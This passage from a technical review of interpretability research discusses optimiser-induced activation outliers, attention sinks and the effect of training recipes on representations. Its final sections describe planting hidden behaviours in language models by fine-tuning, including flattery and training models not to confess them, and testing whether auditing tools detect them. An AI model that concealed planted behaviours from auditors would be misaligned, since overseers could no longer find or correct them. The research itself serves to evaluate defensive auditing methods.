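The next possible explanation was rounding. Computers store a network's numbers with few digits and lose precision when they add a small number to a large one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should damage it. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every weight table in the model by a random rotation or its inverse, as in the argument above, and the loss hardly changed. Changing the random seed affected the loss much more.

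Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients also span many sizes. To test this, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer rotates what it reads from the residual stream by the same matrix and rotates its output back, so all layers compute in one set of coordinates and the residual stream uses another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share coordinates. Each rotation is next to a learned matrix that could absorb it, so neither change affects what the network can compute.

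| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Far above 3 | The same, since the coordinates coincide |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the ordinary transformer |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis to work. In the shared-rotation model, outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, but not in the residual stream itself.

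After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each stored weight separately. They called this conclusion provisional and wrote that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. They had not trained a model with a different optimiser.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

If the gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step points along $(1, 1)$, ignoring the minus sign, because Adam divides each entry by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam steps along $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original axes. The direction of Adam's first step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the starting point and loss surface are the same.

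SGD steps along $(3, 4)$ in the first case, which is the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. In the second it steps along $(5, 0)$, which becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ after turning back. In symbols, rotating both the weights and the gradient rotates the whole update:

$$R\theta - \alpha Rg = R(\theta - \alpha g)$$

This property is called rotational equivariance. Momentum preserves it, because the running average of rotated gradients equals the rotated running average of the original gradients. Adam lacks it, as the example shows. SGD can still reach a solution whose features lie along the axes, but this is very unlikely because it treats all directions alike.

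### Training the same transformer with SGD

The missing experiment takes little compute in a small model. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, develops clear outliers. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises during training and ends above 100. When the same transformer is trained to the same loss using SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stays at about 0 throughout.

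This result is not conclusive for transformers in general, because it comes from one small model on one unusually simple kind of text. The two runs also differed in length, because Adam reached that loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps. The extra steps in the other run probably don't explain its missing outliers, since more training made outliers larger under Adam. Still, an experiment that trained both arms for the same time would be better.

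Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) provided one in *From Attention to Activation* and also tested larger models. They separated the outliers from another oddity of language models that researchers had suspected of causing them.

### Attention sinks have a different cause

In GPT-2 Medium, a 350-million-parameter language model, the first token of a text receives 52 per cent of all attention, even though it often carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues traced the effect to the softmax function, which turns a head's scores for the available tokens into attention weights. These weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is the natural choice because language models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes the first token the only one available to all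 of them.

Their remedy, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If a head gives each of four tokens a score of −5, ordinary softmax assigns each token a quarter of the head's attention, while softmax-1 assigns less than 3 per cent to all four combined. In otherwise identical 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, replacing softmax with softmax-1 cut the share of attention on the first token from 46 to 4 per cent without reducing performance. When every token could instead see the first ten tokens, the attention sink moved to the fifth token.

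This points to the architecture as the cause of the sink. The outliers, however, remained.

### The ablation

To find the cause of the outliers, Kaul and colleagues trained fourteen versions of the 130-million-parameter model on web text. Perplexity, the first measure below, is a standard transformation of the loss, and lower is better. The "first token" column gives the percentage of cases in which an attention head processing a token attends most to the first token. "Largest value" is the largest activation, averaged over layers. "RMSNorm, many scales" keeps a learned scale for each coordinate, while "RMSNorm, one scale" is the kind Elhage and colleagues used. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output.

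| Biases | Position encoding | Normalisation | Optimiser | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | First token (%) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | No | 26.9 | 291.7 | 33.3 | 1675.9 |
| No | Absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | No | 26.9 | 263.7 | 30.8 | 1104.0 |
| No | None | LayerNorm | Adam | No | 27.4 | 283.3 | 19.7 | 1478.7 |
| No | Rotary | LayerNorm | Adam | No | 25.6 | 391.9 | 33.6 | 2577.4 |
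| No | Absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | Yes | 26.5 | 244.7 | 2.2 | 648.6 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, many scales | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 230.4 | 2.6 | 628.6 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 140.0 | 2.0 | 432.0 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | RMSProp | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 2.1 | 302.2 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | SGD with momentum | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
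| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | SGD | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 43.5 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | No | 27.3 | 323.0 | 23.1 | 726.4 |
| No | Absolute | RMSNorm, many scales | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.7 | 380.9 | 2.5 | 737.2 |
| No | Absolute | LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.6 | 188.4 | 2.3 | 514.6 |

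With Adam as the optimiser, no change to the network brought the kurtosis below 140. In the network with one scale and softmax-1, switching from Adam to SGD with momentum lowered it to 5.0. That model also reached a better perplexity than the Adam model, so a failure to learn cannot explain the missing outliers. The two SGD models, with and without momentum, trained for eight times as many steps as the others. The one without momentum still ended with a much worse perplexity, so its result is weaker evidence.

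Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to the running averages of both the gradients and their squares, but their own results suggest that the average of the squares is mainly responsible. SGD with momentum, which averages only the gradients, produced almost no outliers. RMSProp, an older optimiser that averages only the squares, reached a kurtosis of 70.5. Averaging the gradients as well may well make the outliers worse, since Adam keeps both averages and its kurtosis was twice as high as RMSProp's.

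OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed for the purpose, deals with the unequal training times. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and transforms the step back:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\, Q^\top\, \text{Adam}(Q\,g)$$

Like Adam, OrthoAdam divides the update entry by entry, but it uses different axes from those in which the network stores its weights. After the same number of training steps, the model trained with OrthoAdam had almost the same perplexity as the one trained with Adam (26.8 against 26.6), but its kurtosis was 3.0 instead of 140.0. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two optimisers differ in little apart from their axes.

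The last rows suggest that the optimiser is not the only cause. Changing from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis only from 244.7 to 188.4 with LayerNorm, and raised it from 230.4 to 380.9 with an RMSNorm that has a separate scale for each coordinate. Removing the outliers therefore required both a different optimiser and a suitable network. The table has no results for SGD with LayerNorm, so it does not show whether per-coordinate scales can produce outliers under SGD too. It also does not report the spread across seeds, which hardly matters for a fall from 140 to 3 but does matter for the smaller differences. For example, using one scale instead of many lowered the kurtosis by about 40 per cent here, whereas Elhage and colleagues found slightly heavier tails after a similar change.

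### The optimiser's effect in two model families

OrthoAdam is supposed to prevent outliers, so its figure of 323.0 with ordinary softmax looks like a contradiction. In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately from the others. The models below have 130 million parameters. Llama 2 is a family of language models from Meta.

| Model | Softmax-1 | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token (%) |
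|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | No | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | No | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | No | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

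In GPT-2, changing the optimiser removed most of the outliers in tokens after the first, but those in the first token largely remained, presumably because it still served as an attention sink. The 323.0 in the ablation probably also reflects the first token. Changing the softmax removed the sink but did not affect the other outliers. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate solutions.

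The Llama 2 rows fit that conclusion less well. OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis of the other tokens, which was 170.0 without it and 169.5 with it. It reduced the kurtosis only when combined with softmax-1. A researcher who had swapped the optimiser on an ordinary Llama 2 model would have reported that the outliers seem to come from the architecture, since they persisted when the training method changed. The same swap on GPT-2 would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. A crossed design is meant to detect when the optimiser's effect depends on the architecture in this way.

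Attention sinks persisted in both model families when Adam was replaced with OrthoAdam. This supports an architectural explanation, but OrthoAdam differs from Adam only in the coordinate axes it uses. Neither table includes a model trained using SGD with ordinary softmax.

The two changes together had the same effect in larger models. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, they lowered the kurtosis of the first token from 1,656.5 to 3.1 and that of the other tokens from 351.9 to 3.0. Each token's vector in that model has 2,048 coordinates, so the first token's kurtosis was close to the maximum possible before the changes, which means that most of the vector's length lay along a single axis.

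Outliers also make it harder to compress a model by storing each number in fewer bits, because a few huge values widen the range those bits must cover. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the perplexity of the Adam-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model from 13.4 to 3,577.7, but raised that of the model with both changes only from 13.3 to 13.6.

The outliers appear on the same coordinates whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are an artefact of the optimiser and correspond to no meaningful feature of the text. The main consequence for interpretability is that someone trying to work out which concept such a coordinate encodes might be looking for one that doesn't exist. In the paper's Adam-trained model, the coordinates with outsized weights also had unusually small averages of squared gradients. Adam divides by the root of that average, so a small value produces large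 steps. This mechanism is plausible, but the correlation does not establish which came first.

### One change, two descriptions

The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues had almost no outliers, although Adam trained it. OrthoAdam also removed them, with the layers left unrotated. These are nearly the same experiment. Suppose a network stores weights $\phi$ but computes with $\theta = Q^\top\phi$, where $Q$ is fixed. The gradient for the stored weights is $Qg$, so ordinary Adam changes $\phi$ by $-\alpha\,\text{Adam}(Qg)$. The weights that the network computes with then change by

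$$\Delta\theta = Q^\top\Delta\phi = -\alpha\,Q^\top\,\text{Adam}(Q\,g)$$

which is OrthoAdam's step. The two experiments used somewhat different rotations, but the principle is the same. Elhage and colleagues described theirs as a change to the transformer, and Kaul and colleagues described theirs as a new optimiser.

The outliers come from the alignment between the axes along which Adam rescales its steps and the axes that the layers share. An ordinary transformer has this alignment by default, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream coordinate by coordinate. Changing either the optimiser or the architecture can break the alignment, so the effect cannot be attributed cleanly to one or the other.

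Pascanu and colleagues make a similar point in their argument that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce. Their example is Powerpropagation, an existing method for training sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It replaces each weight $\theta$ by a power of another number, $\phi$. In the simplest case, where $\theta = \phi^2$ and $\phi$ is positive, a small SGD step on $\phi$ changes the weight by

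$$\Delta\theta \approx 2\phi\,\Delta\phi = -4\alpha\,\theta\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$. A weight of 0.01 thus moves a hundred times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, and engineers can later delete them with little harm. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one could leave the network as it was and build the factor $\theta$ into the optimiser instead.

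They raise the objection that the bias need not go into the optimiser, since changing how the model is parameterised can do whatever an optimiser can do. They do not dispute that equivalence, but reply that some biases are easier to build in one way than the other, and that nobody can redesign a large model that has already been trained, whereas its next optimiser can still be chosen. Powerpropagation also depends on the optimiser. Applying plain Adam to $\phi$ makes it much less effective, because Adam's rescaling cancels much of the difference between large and small weights.

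Networks that can compute the same functions may still behave differently after training. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a single image to reproduce their input. A stack of linear layers can compute essentially the same functions as one linear layer, provided no layer in between is too narrow. But after training with gradient descent, the stack tended to output the training image whatever input it received, while the single layer produced something like random noise for unfamiliar images.

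### Muon and directions that no rotation can hide

The experiments on outliers date from a time when almost everyone trained language models with Adam or a close relative. Muon works differently. It treats the averaged gradient of a weight table as a matrix $M$ and splits it into two sets of directions, $U$ and $V$, and a list of strengths, $S$. It then sets all the strengths to 1:

$$M = U S V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{step along } U V^\top$$

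Rotating the table's coordinates changes $M$ to $RM$ and $U$ to $RU$, so the step becomes $RUV^\top$ and rotates too. For a table with one column and the gradient $(3, 4)$, the only strength is 5 and the step is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction as SGD's step. If Adam's entry-by-entry division causes the outliers, Muon should not create them in the tables it trains.

That is a prediction from algebra, but engineers who use Muon usually still train some parameters with AdamW, including the per-coordinate scales in the normalisation. In Kaul and colleagues' models, those scales were associated with high kurtosis even under OrthoAdam, so outliers might return through them. Even without outliers, Muon does not necessarily make every structure easier to read. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, it made the last digit of a number easier to read off in two architectures and slightly harder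 in the third.

A network can also have special directions that don't depend on its coordinate axes. In 2026, Guda took the direction that a language model's output layer associates with the token the model is about to predict, and measured how the rest of the residual stream is organised around it. This direction rotates with the network, so kurtosis would not detect this kind of structure. Guda found that the direction lay 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most between prompts. That is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

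Guda also scrambled groups of directions while models were generating text. Scrambling the group with the most variation (after removing the prediction direction) changed the output at about the first token on average, while scrambling a random group of twelve directions took about 23 tokens to have an effect. Part of that gap is expected, because directions with more variation carry more of the activation. Guda compared existing models from six architecture families and found that the number of dimensions in the first group did not grow with the width of the model. This comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training practices the families share. Training one of these architectures once with AdamW and once with Muon would be a more direct test.

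### Whether the optimiser changes what a network retains

Pascanu and colleagues expect optimisers to affect much more than outliers. They point out that SGD and Adam adjust each weight as if the others were fixed. If several weights could each correct the same error, all of them move, and together they overshoot. The later corrections push the representation into unnecessary directions. Shampoo estimates how changes in one weight affect the gradient of another, so it should avoid some of this overshoot and leave a more compact representation.

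In Pascanu and colleagues' experiment with scrambled digits, Shampoo produced a compact representation and performed best across the three tasks. They tuned each optimiser separately and used ten seeds. They stopped training on each task according to its test error, so Shampoo's advantage came mainly from forgetting less. This use of test data makes the accuracy figures somewhat optimistic for every optimiser.

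They then trained a small network on pairs of digits in turn (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on), making one pass through the data for each pair. At the end, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. The one trained with Shampoo had forgotten a good deal but could still recognise some earlier digits, and its representations of different digits overlapped less. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference, so the size of Adam's steps probably does not explain it.

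These results are only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because Shampoo differs from Adam in more than its handling of interactions between weights. It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain in a language model trained on all kinds of text mixed together, where forgetting earlier tasks is less of a problem.

### Results derived for gradient descent

Mathematical results about neural networks often assume plain gradient descent, but most large models have been trained with Adam. Whether such a result also applies to Adam depends on which properties of the update its proof uses.

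Zhang and colleagues prove one for a single linear layer that learns to reproduce one training example, $\hat{x}$. For a new input $x$, the trained layer returns

$$f(x) = x_{\parallel} + R_0\,x_{\perp}$$

where $x_{\parallel}$ is the part of $x$ that points along the training example, $x_{\perp}$ is the part perpendicular to it, and $R_0$ is a random matrix left over from the initial weights. The layer has learned to copy anything along $\hat{x}$ and has learned nothing about the rest.

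The theorem holds for SGD because every SGD step changes the layer only along $\hat{x}$. Suppose the training example is $(3, 4)$ and the test input is $(4, -3)$, which is perpendicular to it. SGD changes each row of the weight table by a multiple of $(3, 4)$, whose product with the test input is $3 \times 4 - 4 \times 3 = 0$, so the output for the test input never changes. Adam's first step changes each row by a multiple of $(1, 1)$, whose product with the test input is 1, so the output does change. The theorem therefore fails for Adam on the same layer and data, for the same reason that Adam privileges the axes of the residual stream.

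van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, found a case in which half of a theory survived. They wanted to describe how representations develop in any sufficiently large network, whatever its architecture. They considered two training inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with target outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and assumed only that the network maps inputs smoothly to representations and representations smoothly to outputs. Gradient descent then leads to three equations for how far apart the two representations and the two outputs are during training. The architecture enters only through two constants, $\tau_h$ and $\tau_y$, which set how fast the two maps learn.

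If the initial weights are small, the theory predicts that the representations end up a distance $D$ apart, where

$$D^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\|x_2 - x_1\|\,\|y_2 - y_1\|$$

Two inputs with the same target should therefore end up with the same representation. Once the two constants were fitted, the equations matched the training of networks with different connections and activation functions, including convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. To check that the fit did not come merely from having two adjustable constants, van Rossem and Saxe altered the equations in four ways. The error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61.

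They then trained the standard 20-layer network with Adam. The equations no longer described its training well, especially early on, but the predictions about the final representations mostly held. On the XOR task, which has four inputs and two possible outputs, the representations of inputs with the same output merged when the initial weights were small and stayed separate when they were large. On a task with small images of blobs, the network discarded a blob's vertical position when it only had to output the horizontal one, and vice versa.

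van Rossem and Saxe explain this by an intuition that does not depend on the details of the optimiser. If two inputs have nearby representations and need the same output, moving one representation towards the other also corrects its output. If they need different outputs, their representations have to separate. Any method that reduces the error in small steps should feel both pressures, even if it takes a different route or moves at a different speed.

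In a two-layer network with small initial weights, only one of the two pairs in the XOR task merged under SGD, contrary to the theory's prediction. The prediction also failed for this network under Adam. Depth therefore seems to matter for this structure under both optimisers, as one would expect if the effect came from the architecture.

However, the evidence for agreement under Adam is mostly plots. For handwritten digits under SGD, van Rossem and Saxe report a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and measured distances, or 0.51 when they leave out pairs of the same digit. They say the predictions still hold up well under Adam, but they don't specify how close the results must be to count as the same.

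In van Rossem and Saxe's small networks, the path of training depended on the optimiser, but the final representations looked much the same. This is a reason for caution about Xu's work on weight drift, which also concerned the path of training. The optimiser does affect the finished network in the case of the outliers in the residual stream.

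## Changing the training objective or recipe

Swapping Adam for SGD doesn't change the loss function or the data, so both networks still learn the same task. A change of objective or recipe may alter what the loss rewards, which examples the network sees, or when in training it sees them. Two networks trained in these different ways may have learned different things, so the researcher has to match more between them before concluding much from a difference inside them.

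Models trained on different objectives often can't be matched at equal loss. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a model that predicts the next token with a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Both trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps. Their losses can't be compared because they measure performance on different tasks. Matching training time doesn't work either, because the next-token model had begun to overfit by step 14,000 while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. The models' stories also differed. The next-token model began 99.8 per cent of its stories with the same word, while 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's five-word openings were unique.

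### Image networks trained on different tasks

Work on image networks raised the question early. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted the units of a convolutional network that detect something a person could name, such as a lamp or a wheel. They used images in which people had labelled almost every pixel. For each unit they marked the regions $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the regions $L$ that carried a given label:

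$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector if this overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 pixels to pass it ($8/192 \approx 0.042$). Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the relative order of the networks.

They applied the method to versions of AlexNet, an early image network, trained on object labels, scene labels or one of ten self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. These tasks included adding colour to grey photographs and working out the order of video frames. The number of detectors varied with the task, and training on scenes produced more detectors for objects and parts than training on object photographs did. So AlexNet's architecture does not by itself determine how many nameable units it has. However, the comparison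 does not isolate the effect of the objective, because some of the self-supervised networks used a modified AlexNet, and learning from video or sound requires different data.

Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although such a rotation need not affect accuracy. Networks matched on accuracy in an experiment can therefore still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

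*How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* kept more of the experiment constant by varying only the training pipeline. Gavrikov and colleagues compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with recipes that included distorting the images, training on images altered to fool the network (adversarial training), self-supervised learning, and longer schedules with many small refinements. They replaced one layer's weights with random values and measured the distance between the old and new output probabilities as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If a two-class output goes from 90:10 to 10:90, for example, the distance is about 0.78. They call a layer critical if the distance is large and auxiliary if it is near zero.

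One convolution in the third of the network's four stages scored 36 per cent on average across the fifty networks. In a network trained with PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into the photographs, the same layer scored 95 per cent. No layer in this collection was auxiliary under every recipe, although earlier studies had found layers that seemed dispensable in general. Stronger adversarial training made more of the network critical, while several self-supervised methods left many deep layers auxiliary.

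A few layers were critical under all fifty recipes, including the first convolution and the final classifier. The architecture makes this expected, because ResNet-50's skip connections bypass most of its layers but not the first or the last. The layer that resizes the image on the first stage's skip connection was also critical in every network, probably for the same reason.

The networks were not matched on accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and average criticality was −0.46 overall but only −0.17 without the adversarially trained networks, so accuracy probably explains little of the variation among the others. A greater weakness is that most recipes were used to train only one network. The largest differences between recipes are probably too large for the random seed to explain, but confirming the smaller ones would require more runs.

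### Planted behaviours and the traces they leave

For language models, the same question now matters in practice because of how researchers test interpretability tools. They train a model to show a known behaviour, then check whether the tool can detect it without information about what it is. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The test is informative only if the planted behaviour resembles, in the model's internals, one that arises in ordinary training.

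The usual way to plant a behaviour is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce given texts. These may be transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or invented documents, such as news articles, that describe it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves detectable traces in a model's activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over 10,000 samples, separately for each of the first five tokens. The average differences corresponded to words about the planted behaviour, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Adding amplified versions of these differences to the model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

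They tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model acting as an automated investigator identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of them when it had these activation differences and could send five prompts. An investigator without the differences identified the aim in 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the average difference $\delta$ and set the fine-tuned model's activation $h$ back to the original model's value $h_0$ along that one direction:

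$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\delta\,\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,(h_0 - h)$$

The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected under the overfitting explanation. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no clearer than the effect of control directions.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator usually failed. But the models trained on mixed data had often learned the planted facts less well, especially the one built on Llama 3.2, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

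In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the recipe in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They planted fourteen behaviours, including flattering the user and scepticism towards AI regulation, using either transcripts or documents. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop the model confessing the behaviour. This produced 56 models, one for each combination. An automated investigator questioned each model, using one tool at a time, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

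With the same architecture and the same fourteen behaviours, the success rate averaged over the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Behaviours trained in with documents were easier to detect than those trained in with transcripts. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group. In the models with the more robust training against confession, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with plain conversation. Someone who had tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that made the investigator slightly less successful on those models.

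These rates also depend on the investigator, which never used one text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not adjust the models so that each planting method produced an equally strong behaviour. A behaviour that shows up more often is easier to find regardless of the model's activations, so the gap between 51.3 and 22.2 per cent may partly reflect how the models behave.

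### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed much of this ambiguity. They planted three harmless behaviours in models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters. They used seven training methods and two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, base model and training method, for a total of 42. They trained another 19 to repeat part of the experiment with the data reordered or regenerated, bringing the total to 61.

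Besides fine-tuning on transcripts and documents, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss for supervised fine-tuning is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

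Here $p_0$ is the probability before this stage of training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose training doubles the probability of both answers. The supervised loss on the preferred answer falls by $\log 2$, but the DPO loss stays the same, because it depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability grows relative to the other's. In the food and submarine pairs, the two answers were meant to differ only in the planted behaviour. DPO should therefore mainly train that behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to match the topic and style of the training texts.

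Six of the methods train the model after it has finished its normal training, using transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which the paper calls integrated training, is closer to the way a behaviour might arise by accident. The researchers changed or added less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs in OLMo's original training data and reran the whole preference-training stage.

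To match the strength of the behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often it appeared in answers to 435 relevant prompts and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the methods agreed. Nearly all the models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model for the same behaviour. The exceptions in the main comparison were two cake models trained on documents, which fell slightly below that range. The researchers also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared in unrelated conversations. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because these failed another check: an investigator could often guess the behaviour from ordinary output alone.

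They then tried four techniques, all applied to the difference between the activations of the trained model and those of an earlier version:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Steering adds the average difference to the activations while the model writes, which should exaggerate whatever training changed.
- The logit lens translates activations in a middle or late layer directly into probabilities over words.
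- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for the way representations change from layer to layer.

For the oracle and steering, an investigator that did not know the behaviour had to guess it. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour counted relevant words. A fifth technique, sparse autoencoders, was too noisy to include, with only one of twelve models scoring above the noise level on the main measure.

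The submarine models built on OLMo show that equal behaviour is a poor guide to interpretability. The lens columns give the total probability, in per cent, that the logit lens assigned to relevant words.

| Training method | Answers with submarines (%) | Lens, second-last layer | Lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
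| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9 | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2 | 0.3 | 68.7 |

Before this training, OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7 per cent of its answers. All five methods raised this to between 75 and 81 per cent, but the last-layer scores differ by a factor of 20. The model trained on unmixed transcripts has the highest score in the last layer and the lowest in the layer before it. If supervised fine-tuning were easier to detect because it also teaches topic and style, it should score higher than DPO in both layers.

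The ranking of the methods rarely carried over from one behaviour to another. With Italian food, the model trained on mixed preference pairs scored 1.9 per cent in the second-last layer, and the two transcript models scored about 0.01. With the cake facts, the document-trained models scored highest, at 2.1 and 2.4 per cent in the last layer. Many of the low lens scores for cake and food are no higher than noise, so their exact order means little, but the ranking also differed between behaviours under the other techniques. Replacing OLMo with Gemma left the ranking for Italian food much the same under the oracle and steering, but changed it substantially for the cake facts.

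Integrated training gave the most consistently low scores, with the lowest or nearly the lowest for every behaviour in both base models under the oracle and steering. The oracle identified the behaviour in 10.8 per cent of attempts on the integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across all the trained models. Models that had acquired the behaviour by distillation (training on another model's outputs) were generally harder to interpret than the directly trained ones.

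Mixing in unrelated data did not have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo with the oracle, it clearly lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made no real difference four times. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of planted and unrelated data, a ratio at which Minder and colleagues' investigator had usually failed. The matching could plausibly explain the difference, because training for longer to restore a behaviour that mixing has weakened may also restore the trace. But the two studies also used different techniques and mostly different behaviours, so this is a guess.

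Repeating the cake experiment with the data in two other orders changed the interpretability scores very little, and much less than changing the training method did, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be mostly due to chance. However, most techniques did poorly on the cake models in every case, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. Reordering did affect behaviour somewhat. The model trained on mixed preference pairs stated the false facts in 29.7, 24.1 and 23.0 per cent of answers under the three orders, a spread about as large as the 6-point tolerance used for matching.

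Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models with a billion parameters are probably too small for behaviours as sophisticated as deception, and that a love of Italian food only distantly resembles such behaviours. They repeated only part of the experiment with reordered data, and their integrated method changed only one stage of training. A behaviour acquired earlier, while a model first learns from raw text, might leave a different kind of trace. They expect it to be harder to find but did not test this.

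### What the recipe does not reveal

If a technique finds a behaviour in one model but misses it in a differently trained model with the same architecture and equally strong behaviour, its success supports a claim only about models trained in the first way. Benchmarks that plant every behaviour by one method can therefore overstate how well a technique would work on a model that was not trained for the test. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each technique on models trained by many methods, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour.

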